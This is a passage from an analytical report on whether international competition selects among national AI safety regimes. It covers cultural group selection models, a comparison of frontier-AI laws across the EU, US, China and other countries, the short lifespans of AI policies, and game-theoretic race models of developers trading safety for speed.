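Even among small societies that fought constantly, selection by survival was slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used anthropologists' records of local groups in New Guinea to calculate what share disappeared per generation. Among the Mae Enga, a people of the highlands, 18% of clans disappeared every 25 years, typically when a clan lost a war to its neighbours and its members scattered to relatives in other clans. Across the peoples in the study,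 the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%. From these rates, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that a helpful trait would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Let $q$ be the share of clans with a useful trait. Suppose that clans with the trait never die, that a share $e$ of the others dies in each generation, and that the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The odds that a clan has the trait then grow by a constant factor:

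$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{1}{1-e}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

At the median rate, $e$ is 0.167 and the odds rise by a factor of 1.2 per generation. For a useful trait to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. That takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. At the highest rate it takes about 290 years, and at the lowest almost 7,000. In reality, clans with the trait sometimes die out too, which slows its spread.

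Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, thinks even the high extinction rates make selection between groups look stronger than it was. He points out in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that a clan is a very small part of a people who share a language and customs. When one Mae Enga clan destroys another, the winners and losers have much the same culture, so the war does little to change which culture is common. Whole peoples disappeared very slowly, and New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. On the open plains of Eurasia, by contrast, a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometres.

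Turchin's objection also applies to AI. Developers in San Francisco all work under the same federal law, so competition between them, however fierce, cannot favour that law over another country's. Only competition between developers in different countries can do that.

AI rules have so far changed much faster than clans disappeared. President Biden's requirement that developers report their safety tests lasted 15 months before President Trump revoked it. No one could have learned in that time whether the requirement helped or harmed the American industry compared with its rivals.

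The reply is that the same formula can be applied to AI ecosystems with years instead of generations. If ecosystems with one kind of regime grow by a factor of 1.2 a year relative to the rest, their share of world activity goes from 10% to 90% in 24 years. With a factor of 1.5 it takes 11 years. Copying can be faster still. But even 11 years is a long time for a difference in AI rules to last, and the faster growth would have to come from the rules rather than from cheap capital or a large home market. Selection by growth is therefore more plausible for lasting features of a country, such as its liability law or the state's power over companies, than for a particular reporting duty.

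### Chance among a few competitors

When there are few competitors, luck can determine which rules become common. Biologists use the term "drift" for chance changes in how common a trait is. Suppose five countries dominate AI and one country's AI industry collapses in a banking crisis. That country's AI rules would lose most of their influence, however good they were. With 1,000 countries, one such collapse would barely affect which rules are common.

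Population geneticists use a rough rule that drift dominates selection when a trait's advantage is smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of competitors. With five AI ecosystems the threshold is 0.2, so a regime would need to make its ecosystem about 20% more successful than the others before selection clearly outweighed chance. This advantage applies to each round in which one regime can replace another, and a round may last a year or a decade.

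A standard model, the Moran process, shows what this means. In each round, one ecosystem becomes the example to follow, with a probability proportional to its success. Another, chosen at random, drops its own regime and adopts the successful one's. If a new regime starts in one ecosystem and makes it $1+s$ times as successful as each of the others, the chance that it eventually takes over everywhere is

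$$\rho = \frac{1-1/(1+s)}{1-1/(1+s)^N}$$

With no advantage at all, the chance is 1/N.

| Effect of the new regime on success | Chance of taking over among 5 | Chance of taking over among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 12.2% | almost 0 |
| None | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| 3% higher | 21.2% | 2.9% |
| 20% higher | 27.9% | 16.7% |
| Twice as high | 51.6% | 50.0% |

Among 1,000 competitors, a 3% advantage makes a regime about 29 times as likely to take over as one with no effect. Among five, the same advantage raises the chance by just over one percentage point, and a regime that makes its country 20% less successful still takes over about one time in eight.

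Selection between states can have fewer independent examples to act on than there are countries, because some countries have far more influence than others. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, describe a survey in which 210 residents of a Fijian village said whom they would ask about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. The chance that two people would learn from the same person ranged from 3.4% to 5.3%, depending on the subject and the year. The chance would be the same if the villagers divided their questions equally among only 19 to 29 people. If most governments look to Washington, Beijing and Brussels for AI rules, nearly 200 countries may amount to three independent examples.

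Several things reduce the role of luck. An AI ecosystem contains many companies, so its growth is less erratic than a single clan's. A regime's advantage could also be well above 20% if AI speeds up its own development, turning a small lead into a large one. The model also leaves out deliberate judgement. A government that knows a foreign industry collapsed for other reasons need not blame that country's AI rules.

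Governments can still learn the wrong lesson from a single event. Boyd and colleagues note that defeat in the Second World War seems to have turned Japan from militarism towards pacifism. They add that if the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway had gone differently and the United States had sued for peace, Japan might have learned that militarism works. A serious AI accident could likewise discredit one approach to regulation, although it might just as easily have happened under a different one.

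### Governments that plan ahead

Selection can explain how a useful institution became common even if no one designed it. But legislators design AI laws, so their aims and the pressures on them may explain those laws better than competition does.

People have designed effective institutions without any rivalry between groups. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* gives the example of Alanya, a Turkish fishing village that was exhausting its fish stocks in the 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, the fishers agreed on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. They did not copy it from a more successful village. Water users in California also worked out their own groundwater-sharing rules without selection between groups. Nearby districts later borrowed and adapted those rules, which might count as such selection.

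Enforcement can work without outside competition. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that modest punishment can sustain considerable cooperation within a single group. Similarly, a regulator that fines careless AI developers can keep them careful whether or not foreign developers are catching up.

American policy gives some support to domestic explanations. Biden and Trump both faced rivalry with China, so that rivalry alone does not explain why they made opposite decisions on the reporting requirement. Anyone who attributes the change to selection between states would have to show that competitive pressure had increased or that it affected the two governments differently.

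Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who helped develop the theory, argues that foresight and selection are compatible. In some of the earliest models of cultural evolution, people combine their own insight with what they learn from others, with any amount of random error. Researchers can use these models to study what happens when people's judgement is good, and when copying successful people corrects bad judgement. Similarly, companies design their products deliberately, but customers still reject many of them.

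The disagreement is partly about the size of the effects. Sceptics can accept that countries with a certain law sometimes grow faster. They can still argue that enactments and repeals matter far more, as in the earlier example with three equal countries, and that these depend mostly on domestic politics.

Governments may also react to competition that never happens. For example, one might repeal a testing rule because a developer makes an empty threat to leave. Selection in the strict sense requires a real difference in success, so evidence that politicians fear competition does not show that selection has occurred.

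### Objections to the theory itself

In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker concluded that group selection "has no useful role to play in psychology or social science". He objects that the term covers too many things, most of which are not alternatives to selection among genes. He also regards cultural evolution as a poor metaphor, because natural selection works on random variation while people change their customs on purpose. When a well-organised state conquers a badly organised one, a historian can explain the outcome without calling it selection.

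Henrich replies that group selection is a method of accounting. One can often describe the same change either by tracking individuals or by separating what happens within groups from what happens between them. Henrich compares the choice to calculating a satellite's orbit, which is possible relative to a passing meteor but much easier relative to the centre of the Earth. Separating the levels is useful when groups grow, die out or attract migrants at different rates.

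Looking at only one group can be misleading. Suppose an AI developer neither loses nor gains anything by publishing a safety fix, but its domestic competitors benefit, so it falls behind them. If there were only one country, selection would favour developers that kept such fixes secret, but with several countries, the practice of publishing them can still spread, as careful testing did in the three-country example.

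The evolutionary biologist Stuart West and colleagues make a narrower objection. According to *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, they regard group selection and the older theory based on individuals and their relatives as two views of the same process. They also argue that most cooperation between unrelated people benefits those who cooperate, so it isn't altruism and needs no special explanation. Suppose a developer spends 2 on shared safety research that is worth 3 to itself and 3 to a domestic competitor. The developer gains 1 and its competitor gains 3. Some group selectionists call this altruistic because the developer falls behind its competitor, but West and colleagues don't, because the developer is better off than if it had done nothing.

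Boyd has answered that the theory does not depend on altruism. If a group punishes people who break its norms, its members obey out of self-interest, and competition can favour groups with more useful norms. AI laws work this way, because a developer that tests its models to avoid a fine makes no sacrifice for the nation. West's objection therefore does little to settle whether selection acts on AI laws.

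Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and their collaborators challenged the mathematics of cultural group selection with models in which helpful behaviour spread less easily through learning from others than through genetic inheritance. One reason is that helpers do worse than selfish neighbours, so people who copy the successful become selfish. Lehmann and Feldman also modelled conformity, the tendency to follow the majority, in groups that formed anew at random every generation. Helpers were rare at first and usually outnumbered, so conformity made them rarer still.

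Boyd and colleagues responded that these results follow from assuming that groups mix faster than local learning can keep them different. They simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two norms, each of which benefited its followers more where it was common. Half the groups started with each norm. People compared themselves with someone from another group 2% of the time. The share of variation that lay between groups, $F_{ST}$, fell from 1 to about 0.2 when differences in success had only a weak effect on copying, but stayed at about 0.8 when the effect was strong.

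Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the same local pressure makes it hard for a good norm to take hold in new groups. In their model, a beneficial norm that began in one group did not spread when people imitated members of all other groups at random. It spread if groups without it died out more often, or if people imitated only a few neighbouring groups. Neither condition fits AI rules well, because states seldom die out and governments look far beyond their neighbours for ideas. A legislature can avoid the difficulty by changing the rule for the whole country at once, but that still leaves unexplained why it does so.

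Evidence about human behaviour supports parts of both positions. Boyd and colleagues point out that the boundary between Romance and Germanic languages still lies roughly where the Roman advance stopped, although people have crossed it in large numbers for 2,000 years. They argue that only strong pressure to fit in could preserve such a difference. For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) interviewed 759 people from nine Kenyan clans and found that people were more willing to cooperate with groups whose cultures resembled their own, as cultural group selection predicts. But people may find it easier to cooperate with those whose customs they understand, which would give the same result without selection.

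The evidence for conformity is weaker. In the experiments that *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* reviews, people tended to copy the highest earners, who were often the most selfish. They also punished others mainly when doing so was likely to benefit them later. These findings weaken versions of the theory that rely on blind conformity or on punishing every breach of a norm. They matter less for AI laws, which courts and inspectors can enforce regardless of people's instincts.

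### What would count against selection

An account of selection is unfalsifiable if it can explain every possible outcome. Its supporters can say that rivalry favored speed if AI rules become looser, or reliability if they become stricter. They can attribute lasting differences to each country's special circumstances, and convergence to selection that has run its course. The argument is also circular if the only evidence that a rule helped its country is that the rule spread. The Price equation does not prevent this, because it holds for any set of figures.

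Henrich cites work by the economist Samuel Bowles as an example of a better approach. Bowles proposed that conflict between groups helped altruism spread among early humans. He specified how genetically different the groups must have been, how much their customs must have evened out reproductive success within them, and how many people must have died in fighting between them. Researchers can look for evidence of each figure, and low enough values would refute the claim.

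For AI, researchers would have to name the rule, the countries, the period and the measure of success before looking at the results. They would also have to say how success is supposed to spread the rule. The following observations would then count against selection.

| If the claim is that | It would count against the claim if |
|---|---|
| a rule spreads because countries that have it grow faster | countries with and without the rule grew equally fast, after allowing for capital, computing power and home market, or the faster growth began before the rule |
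| a rule spreads because it attracts developers | developers chose countries for electricity, staff or customers, and moved to stricter countries as often as to laxer ones |
| a rule spreads because governments copy successful countries | governments copied countries that were losing ground as often as those that were gaining |
| rivalry keeps rules lax, or keeps a costly safeguard in place | the rules stayed the same when rivalry eased, or changed just as much in countries with little exposure to it |
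| rivalry explains the timing of new rules | changes followed elections, accidents and court rulings, whatever rivals were doing |

The small number of leading countries limits what such tests can establish. Suppose two of five countries have strict AI rules and those two grow most slowly. This is weaker evidence that strict rules are a handicap than it looks, because even if the rules had no effect, the two strict countries would come last by chance one time in ten. The many governments that regulate AI without leading its development provide more cases, but only to the extent that they decide independently.

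## Do national AI regimes differ enough, and last long enough, to be selected?

Selection can act on AI rules only if countries have different rules and keep them long enough to affect how well their industries do. By December 2026 all the leading AI countries had some policy on frontier models, but most of the duties these policies placed on developers were less than 18 months old.

### The rules on paper

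The European Union's AI Act imposes the heaviest duties, which apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Two American states have also passed laws on frontier models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. Both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations and place most of their duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

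China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply based on how a model is used, regardless of its size. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could sway public opinion. South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the Western laws, has a computing threshold. Japan's AI Promotion Act and British policy place no specific duty on frontier developers. The table gives the rules as governments enacted them.

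| | Before a frontier model's release | Incident reporting | Enforcing body | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, guard it against theft, notify the Commission | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| US, federal | Voluntary: up to 30 days' government access | None specific to AI | None | None | June 2026 |
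| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours | Attorney General | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| China | Security assessment and registration of the algorithm | Under general cybersecurity rules | Cyberspace Administration | Fines and suspension under cybersecurity and data laws | August 2023 |
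| UK | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | None specific to AI | None | None | No AI act |
| Japan | None; companies should cooperate with government policy | None; the government may investigate harm | None; the government can give advice | None | September 2025 |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life | Monitor incidents and report on risk management to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |

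These regimes differ more in their penalties than in their duties. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion can be fined up to $600 million under the European rules, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. The duties overlap a good deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the research institute CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A developer can use much the same framework in the EU and California.

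National strategies differ even less, because all these governments want a larger AI industry. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the Group of Seven leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Britain published an AI Opportunities Action Plan while its AI bill was pending, and Japan's act is mostly a plan for research and adoption. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the EU's aim of making Europe a global leader in AI and cites research describing China's rules as "strategically lenient" towards its own companies. That leaves safety rules as the part of a regime that selection could act on.

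### The rules in practice

American federal practice departed from the official text within days. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. The National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order's section on the framework states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

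About ten days later the Commerce Department effectively banned two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

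The White House denied in July that it had approved or disapproved an OpenAI release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of licensing and says Congress has not explicitly authorized it. By October the government had not published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not determine which models it covered.

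Washington also relies on promises. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month, with minimum standards for those controls due by the end of January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

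A researcher would therefore record the United States as having no review before release if they went by statutes, but a strict one if they went by events in June 2026. This choice could reverse the result of a test for selection, because the United States has such a large share of frontier development. Going by practice also makes the American and Chinese regimes look more alike, since officials in both countries held back models. But American officials worried mainly about hacking, while Chinese assessments focus on content the state forbids.

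China has the longest record of enforcing AI rules, with hundreds of services registered since 2023. Elsewhere, enforcement has hardly begun. The European Commission could not fine frontier developers until August 2026, and South Korea promised companies at least a year without fines. Few developers outside China have had to change a product because a regulator enforced an AI law, and it is too early to tell how much the written rules burden them.

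### Proposals in Congress

None of the three congressional proposals of late 2026 is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both Acts would leave it to independent organisations to check models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and several Democratic backers, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the companies' own staff used them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost at once, but most of the draft would take effect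 only after 18 months, which is longer than President Biden's reporting requirement lasted.

AI bills have moved slowly. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Their content has changed faster. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, printed in the Federal Register (2025), told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. A 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed for uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced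 AI* (2026). By December, none of the three leading proposals overrode stronger state laws. If that position holds, the United States will have several AI regimes, and comparing "the American regime" with others will make less sense.

### How long AI policies have lasted

Since 2023, governments have reversed or renamed several prominent AI policies in well under two years.

| Policy | Began | Changed | Lifetime |
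|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 | 15 months |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 | 19 months |
| Trump's hands-off policy on frontier models | January 2025 | Executive Order 14409 in June 2026 | 16 months |

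The last of these changes came suddenly. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026, after months of officials dismissing national security risks from AI. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but called off the event, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a version of the order 12 days later (Fortune, 2026).

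Other policies changed before they took effect. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 and later proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. France had suggested extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Kraus links that change to the French developer Mistral, whose co-founder, a former minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company.

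Many of these changes happened at about the same time and in the same direction. In 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU and the Group of Seven all put less emphasis on safety. When countries loosen rules together, the differences between them may not grow.

A list of reversals makes AI policy look less stable than it is, because it leaves out the rules that survived. A rough correction is to divide the total time all the policies have been in force by the number that ended. The four reversed policies in the table lasted 65 months in total. The binding frontier duties in the EU, California and South Korea, the Chinese measures and the Japanese act had been in force for a combined 92 months by December 2026. Dividing the total of 157 months by the four endings gives an average life of a little over three years.

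But both safety institutes still exist under new names. If renaming does not count as an ending, only two policies ended, and the average life rises to about eight years. Five policies that survived and four that ended are far too few for a reliable estimate, and someone else might choose different policies. The calculation mainly shows how much the average depends on what one counts as the lasting trait.

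How long a rule needs depends on the size of its effect. Suppose that the difference between two countries' AI growth rates varies by about 15 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to the rule. A steady advantage of $s$ points a year adds up to $sT$ after $T$ years, while the random variation adds up to about $15\sqrt{T}$. The advantage is twice as large as the noise when

$$T \geq \left(\frac{30}{s}\right)^2$$

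An advantage of 3 points would take 100 years to stand out, and one of 10 points would take nine years. A rule that lasts 15 months would need an advantage of about 27 points a year to stand out. At an average life of just over three years, the advantage would still have to be about 17 points a year.

Selection by growth can act before anyone can measure a rule's effect, but a brief advantage makes only a small difference. A rule that slows an AI industry by 3% a year leaves it less than 4% smaller after 15 months than it would otherwise have been. Imitation based on results is harder still, because a government must be able to see the results before it can act on them.

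Countries also differ in how easily their governments can change the rules. An American president can make or revoke an executive order alone, while the EU needs new legislation even to postpone a deadline written into the AI Act. This difference is older than AI and will probably outlast today's testing rules. Competition might therefore select among countries by how quickly they can revise their rules, even if no single rule lasts long enough to be selected.

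### What makes an institution last

An institution is harder to remove when other arrangements depend on it. Abolishing the AI Act would disrupt the work of standards bodies, inspectors and courts in 27 countries. Companies that have paid to comply may also oppose repeal, because it would spare later competitors the same cost. Fewer arrangements depended on Biden's order, and the next president revoked it by executive order.

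Skills that people learn by working together can outlast the policy that first required them. Kraus allows that the British institute's new name could be largely a rebranding, although the institute also dropped its work on bias and free speech. The American institute received a new task, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Both kept testing models. The SAFE AI Act would build a much stricter regime on the American institute, which suggests that a group of experienced testers can survive several changes in what the government wants from them.

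Names are a poor guide to whether a regime has continued. In September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The order did not in itself change developers' duties.

By contrast, the government had to rebuild its process for reviewing models. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, complained that the administration was reportedly creating "from scratch" a process similar to the one it had abandoned 16 months earlier.

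Regular enforcement also helps a rule last, because companies then hire compliance staff and plan their releases around inspections. China has had more than three years to establish such habits. They are only starting to form in Europe and South Korea, and the American accord depends on companies voluntarily keeping their promises. The AI Act has the complexity of a lasting institution but has had little enforcement so far. The British and American institutes have expertise but little legal power.

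### A simulation of AI use in separate groups

Differences between groups also need some protection from outside influence. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* by simulating two ways to use AI in creative work. People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions but produce most of the work themselves, while those who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the work.

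In every round of the simulation, each person tries to learn a skill from the most skilled person within reach, whose level is $z$. The learner's new level $z_i'$ is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the best of several attempts:

$$z_i' \sim \mathrm{Gumbel}(z-\alpha,\ \beta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far a typical learner falls short of the model, and $\beta$ is how widely the results vary. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both. In their main comparison, using AI as a complement cuts $\alpha$ by 20% and $\beta$ by 5%, while using it as a substitute halves both. People then compare themselves with someone chosen at random, and the more skilled that person is, the more likely people are to adopt that person's way of using AI.

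Substitute use makes the typical learner better straight away. But a group's long-run progress depends on the rare learners who surpass their model, and they become rarer when results vary less. If $N$ people all learn from the same model, the best of them reaches on average

$$z-\alpha+\beta(\ln N+0.577)$$

An example with two separate groups of 100 people, one using AI as a substitute and the other as a complement, shows the trade-off. Both groups have $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=1$ before AI. In the first round, the average substitute user ends up 2.2 below the model and the average complement user 3.5 below. But the best complement user surpasses the model by 0.92, and the best substitute user by only 0.09. The best user in each group becomes its model for the next round, and by the third round the average complement user is ahead of the average substitute user.

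Zhong and colleagues ran their comparison 100 times, starting with 10% of people using AI. The population with complement users overtook the one with substitute users after 18 rounds. Yet when everyone mixed freely, substitute use drove out both complement use and working without AI. Other learning parameters changed the speed but not the outcome. In a mixed population, substitute users can learn from the most skilled complement users, so they benefit from discoveries they seldom make themselves.

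When people interact more with members of their own group, a group of complement users keeps more of the benefit of its discoveries. Zhong and colleagues found that cultural group selection can then favour complement use, provided the boundaries between groups are strong.

The groups in the simulation are sets of people who learn from each other, and there are no governments or laws. The simulation does not estimate how strong the boundaries between real countries are, and the effects of AI on learning are assumptions based on earlier experiments. The condition about boundaries still applies to AI regimes, because a country gains less on its rivals from a good practice if they benefit too.

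### Where one ecosystem ends and another begins

AI ecosystems share many inputs. Developers in most countries use chips that Nvidia designs and that TSMC makes in Taiwan, with machines from the Dutch company ASML. A shortage at any of these companies slows several ecosystems at once, whatever their rules. Export controls are meant to separate American and Chinese chip supplies, but they do so imperfectly. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of it.

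Finished models cross borders even more easily. When a developer publishes a model's weights, companies elsewhere can run and modify it without repeating the training or, in many cases, the safety tests. Methods spread as well. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to figures Abiri cites. All four policies in the table of reversals lasted longer than that. If a rule gives a country's developers a technical lead, rivals may catch up before the lead much affects the country's share of the industry.

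Large developers also belong to more than one ecosystem. Google is an American company that sells in Europe under the AI Act, and its main AI laboratory is based in London. Its growth could count as a success for the American regime, the British one or both. Any measure of whether countries with strict rules gain on others depends on how researchers divide such growth among countries.

These connections weaken the penalty for strict rules as well as the reward. Suppose a testing rule adds $b$ to the growth of a country's AI industry and costs it $c$. If a share $\lambda$ of the benefit and a share $\kappa$ of the cost also reach rival ecosystems, the country's advantage over them is

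$$(1-\lambda)\,b-(1-\kappa)\,c$$

Suppose a country's required tests bring it a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3. With closed borders, it gains 1 on its rivals. If rivals receive a quarter as much benefit and bear none of the cost, that advantage disappears. But foreign developers bear some cost too if they must pass the same tests to sell in the country. If rivals' cost is half the country's own, and they still receive a quarter as much benefit, the country's advantage is 1.5, more than with closed borders.

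Governments can also strengthen the boundaries. In a June 2026 directive, the American government tried to keep foreigners from using two models, and chip controls are meant to keep computing power at home or among allies. If more countries restricted who may buy chips, download weights or use the newest models, each ecosystem would keep more of the gains and losses from its own rules, and selection between AI regimes would strengthen even if no safety rule changed.

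## Does caution cost a country ground in AI?

AI rules can differ between countries for years without affecting which countries succeed. The arguments that rivalry rewards capability and that developers flee strict rules both assume that caution makes a country lose ground. If governments copy successful countries, cautious rules can spread, but only when some cautious countries do well. Sceptics expect any effect of caution on a country's success to be small. Theorists have mostly studied the question with models of races that assume caution is a disadvantage, while economists have measured how privacy rules changed investment.

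### Races that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c-s$, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

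A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, $1-e$ if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ the team does not mind who builds it, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium all $n$ teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to the team, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss are equal when

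$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this value exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and it increases with $\mu$, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When $\mu$ is 1, the least capable team can match the most capable one if it drops all its precautions and the other keeps them all.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on $\Delta$, its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader whose safety is $s$, the second team must lower its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $s(1-e)$. The leader can therefore raise its safety to $\Delta/e$ before the second team has a reason to overtake it, so a team with a longer lead can be more careful.

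The formulas give the following chances of disaster when $\mu$ is 1.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $e=1$ | 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In all these cases, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about capability. The exception is that more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. If $\mu$ is 6 and $e$ is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

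The model defines a team's score so that safety lowers it, so it can't be used to test whether caution means losing ground. It shows how much caution would survive if caution did have that effect.

### When unsafe development spreads by imitation

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked which practices spread when developers copy those who do well. In their main model, developers race in pairs over many rounds. An unsafe developer works $v$ times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but with probability $p$ it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Each round brings a small income, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

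If the prize is large and close, the income from each round hardly matters. Suppose the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to win it, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers would each get half the prize, or 50 a round. Without disasters, two unsafe developers would each get 75 a round because they finish sooner, and an unsafe developer racing a safe one would get 150 a round while the safe one got nothing. The next table allows for disasters.

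| Chance of disaster | Each of two safe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each of two unsafe developers | Practice that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Safe |

To see which practice spreads, add what each earns against its own kind and against the other. At a 60% risk, safe development earns 50 + 0 and unsafe development earns 60 + 30. Unsafe development therefore spreads, even though the developers end up with 30 each when they could have had 50. In general, safe development is better for the developers as a group when $p > 1-1/v$, but it spreads only when

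$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3v}$$

With $v=1.5$, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, a rule that enforces safety makes the developers better off. Above 78%, they would act safely without it. Below 33%, the rule makes them worse off. At a 20% risk, for example, it cuts their earnings from 60 to 50. These figures count only developers' earnings. If a disaster also harmed the public, a safety rule could be worthwhile at much lower risks.

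With more developers in a race, unsafe development spreads even at higher levels of risk, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Regulation can also backfire when the prize is too distant to matter. In one setting from Han and colleagues, developers share an income of 4 a round and precautions cost each safe developer 1, so two safe developers earn 1 each. If the risk of disaster is 40% and inspectors catch unsafe work in 30% of rounds, two unsafe developers would average about 1.09 each. But the inspections make safe development spread, so everyone earns 1. Less monitoring would raise the developers' average income in this setting.

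### Races in which players can respond

Players choose once in the simplest race models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower pace. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's capabilities stay within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

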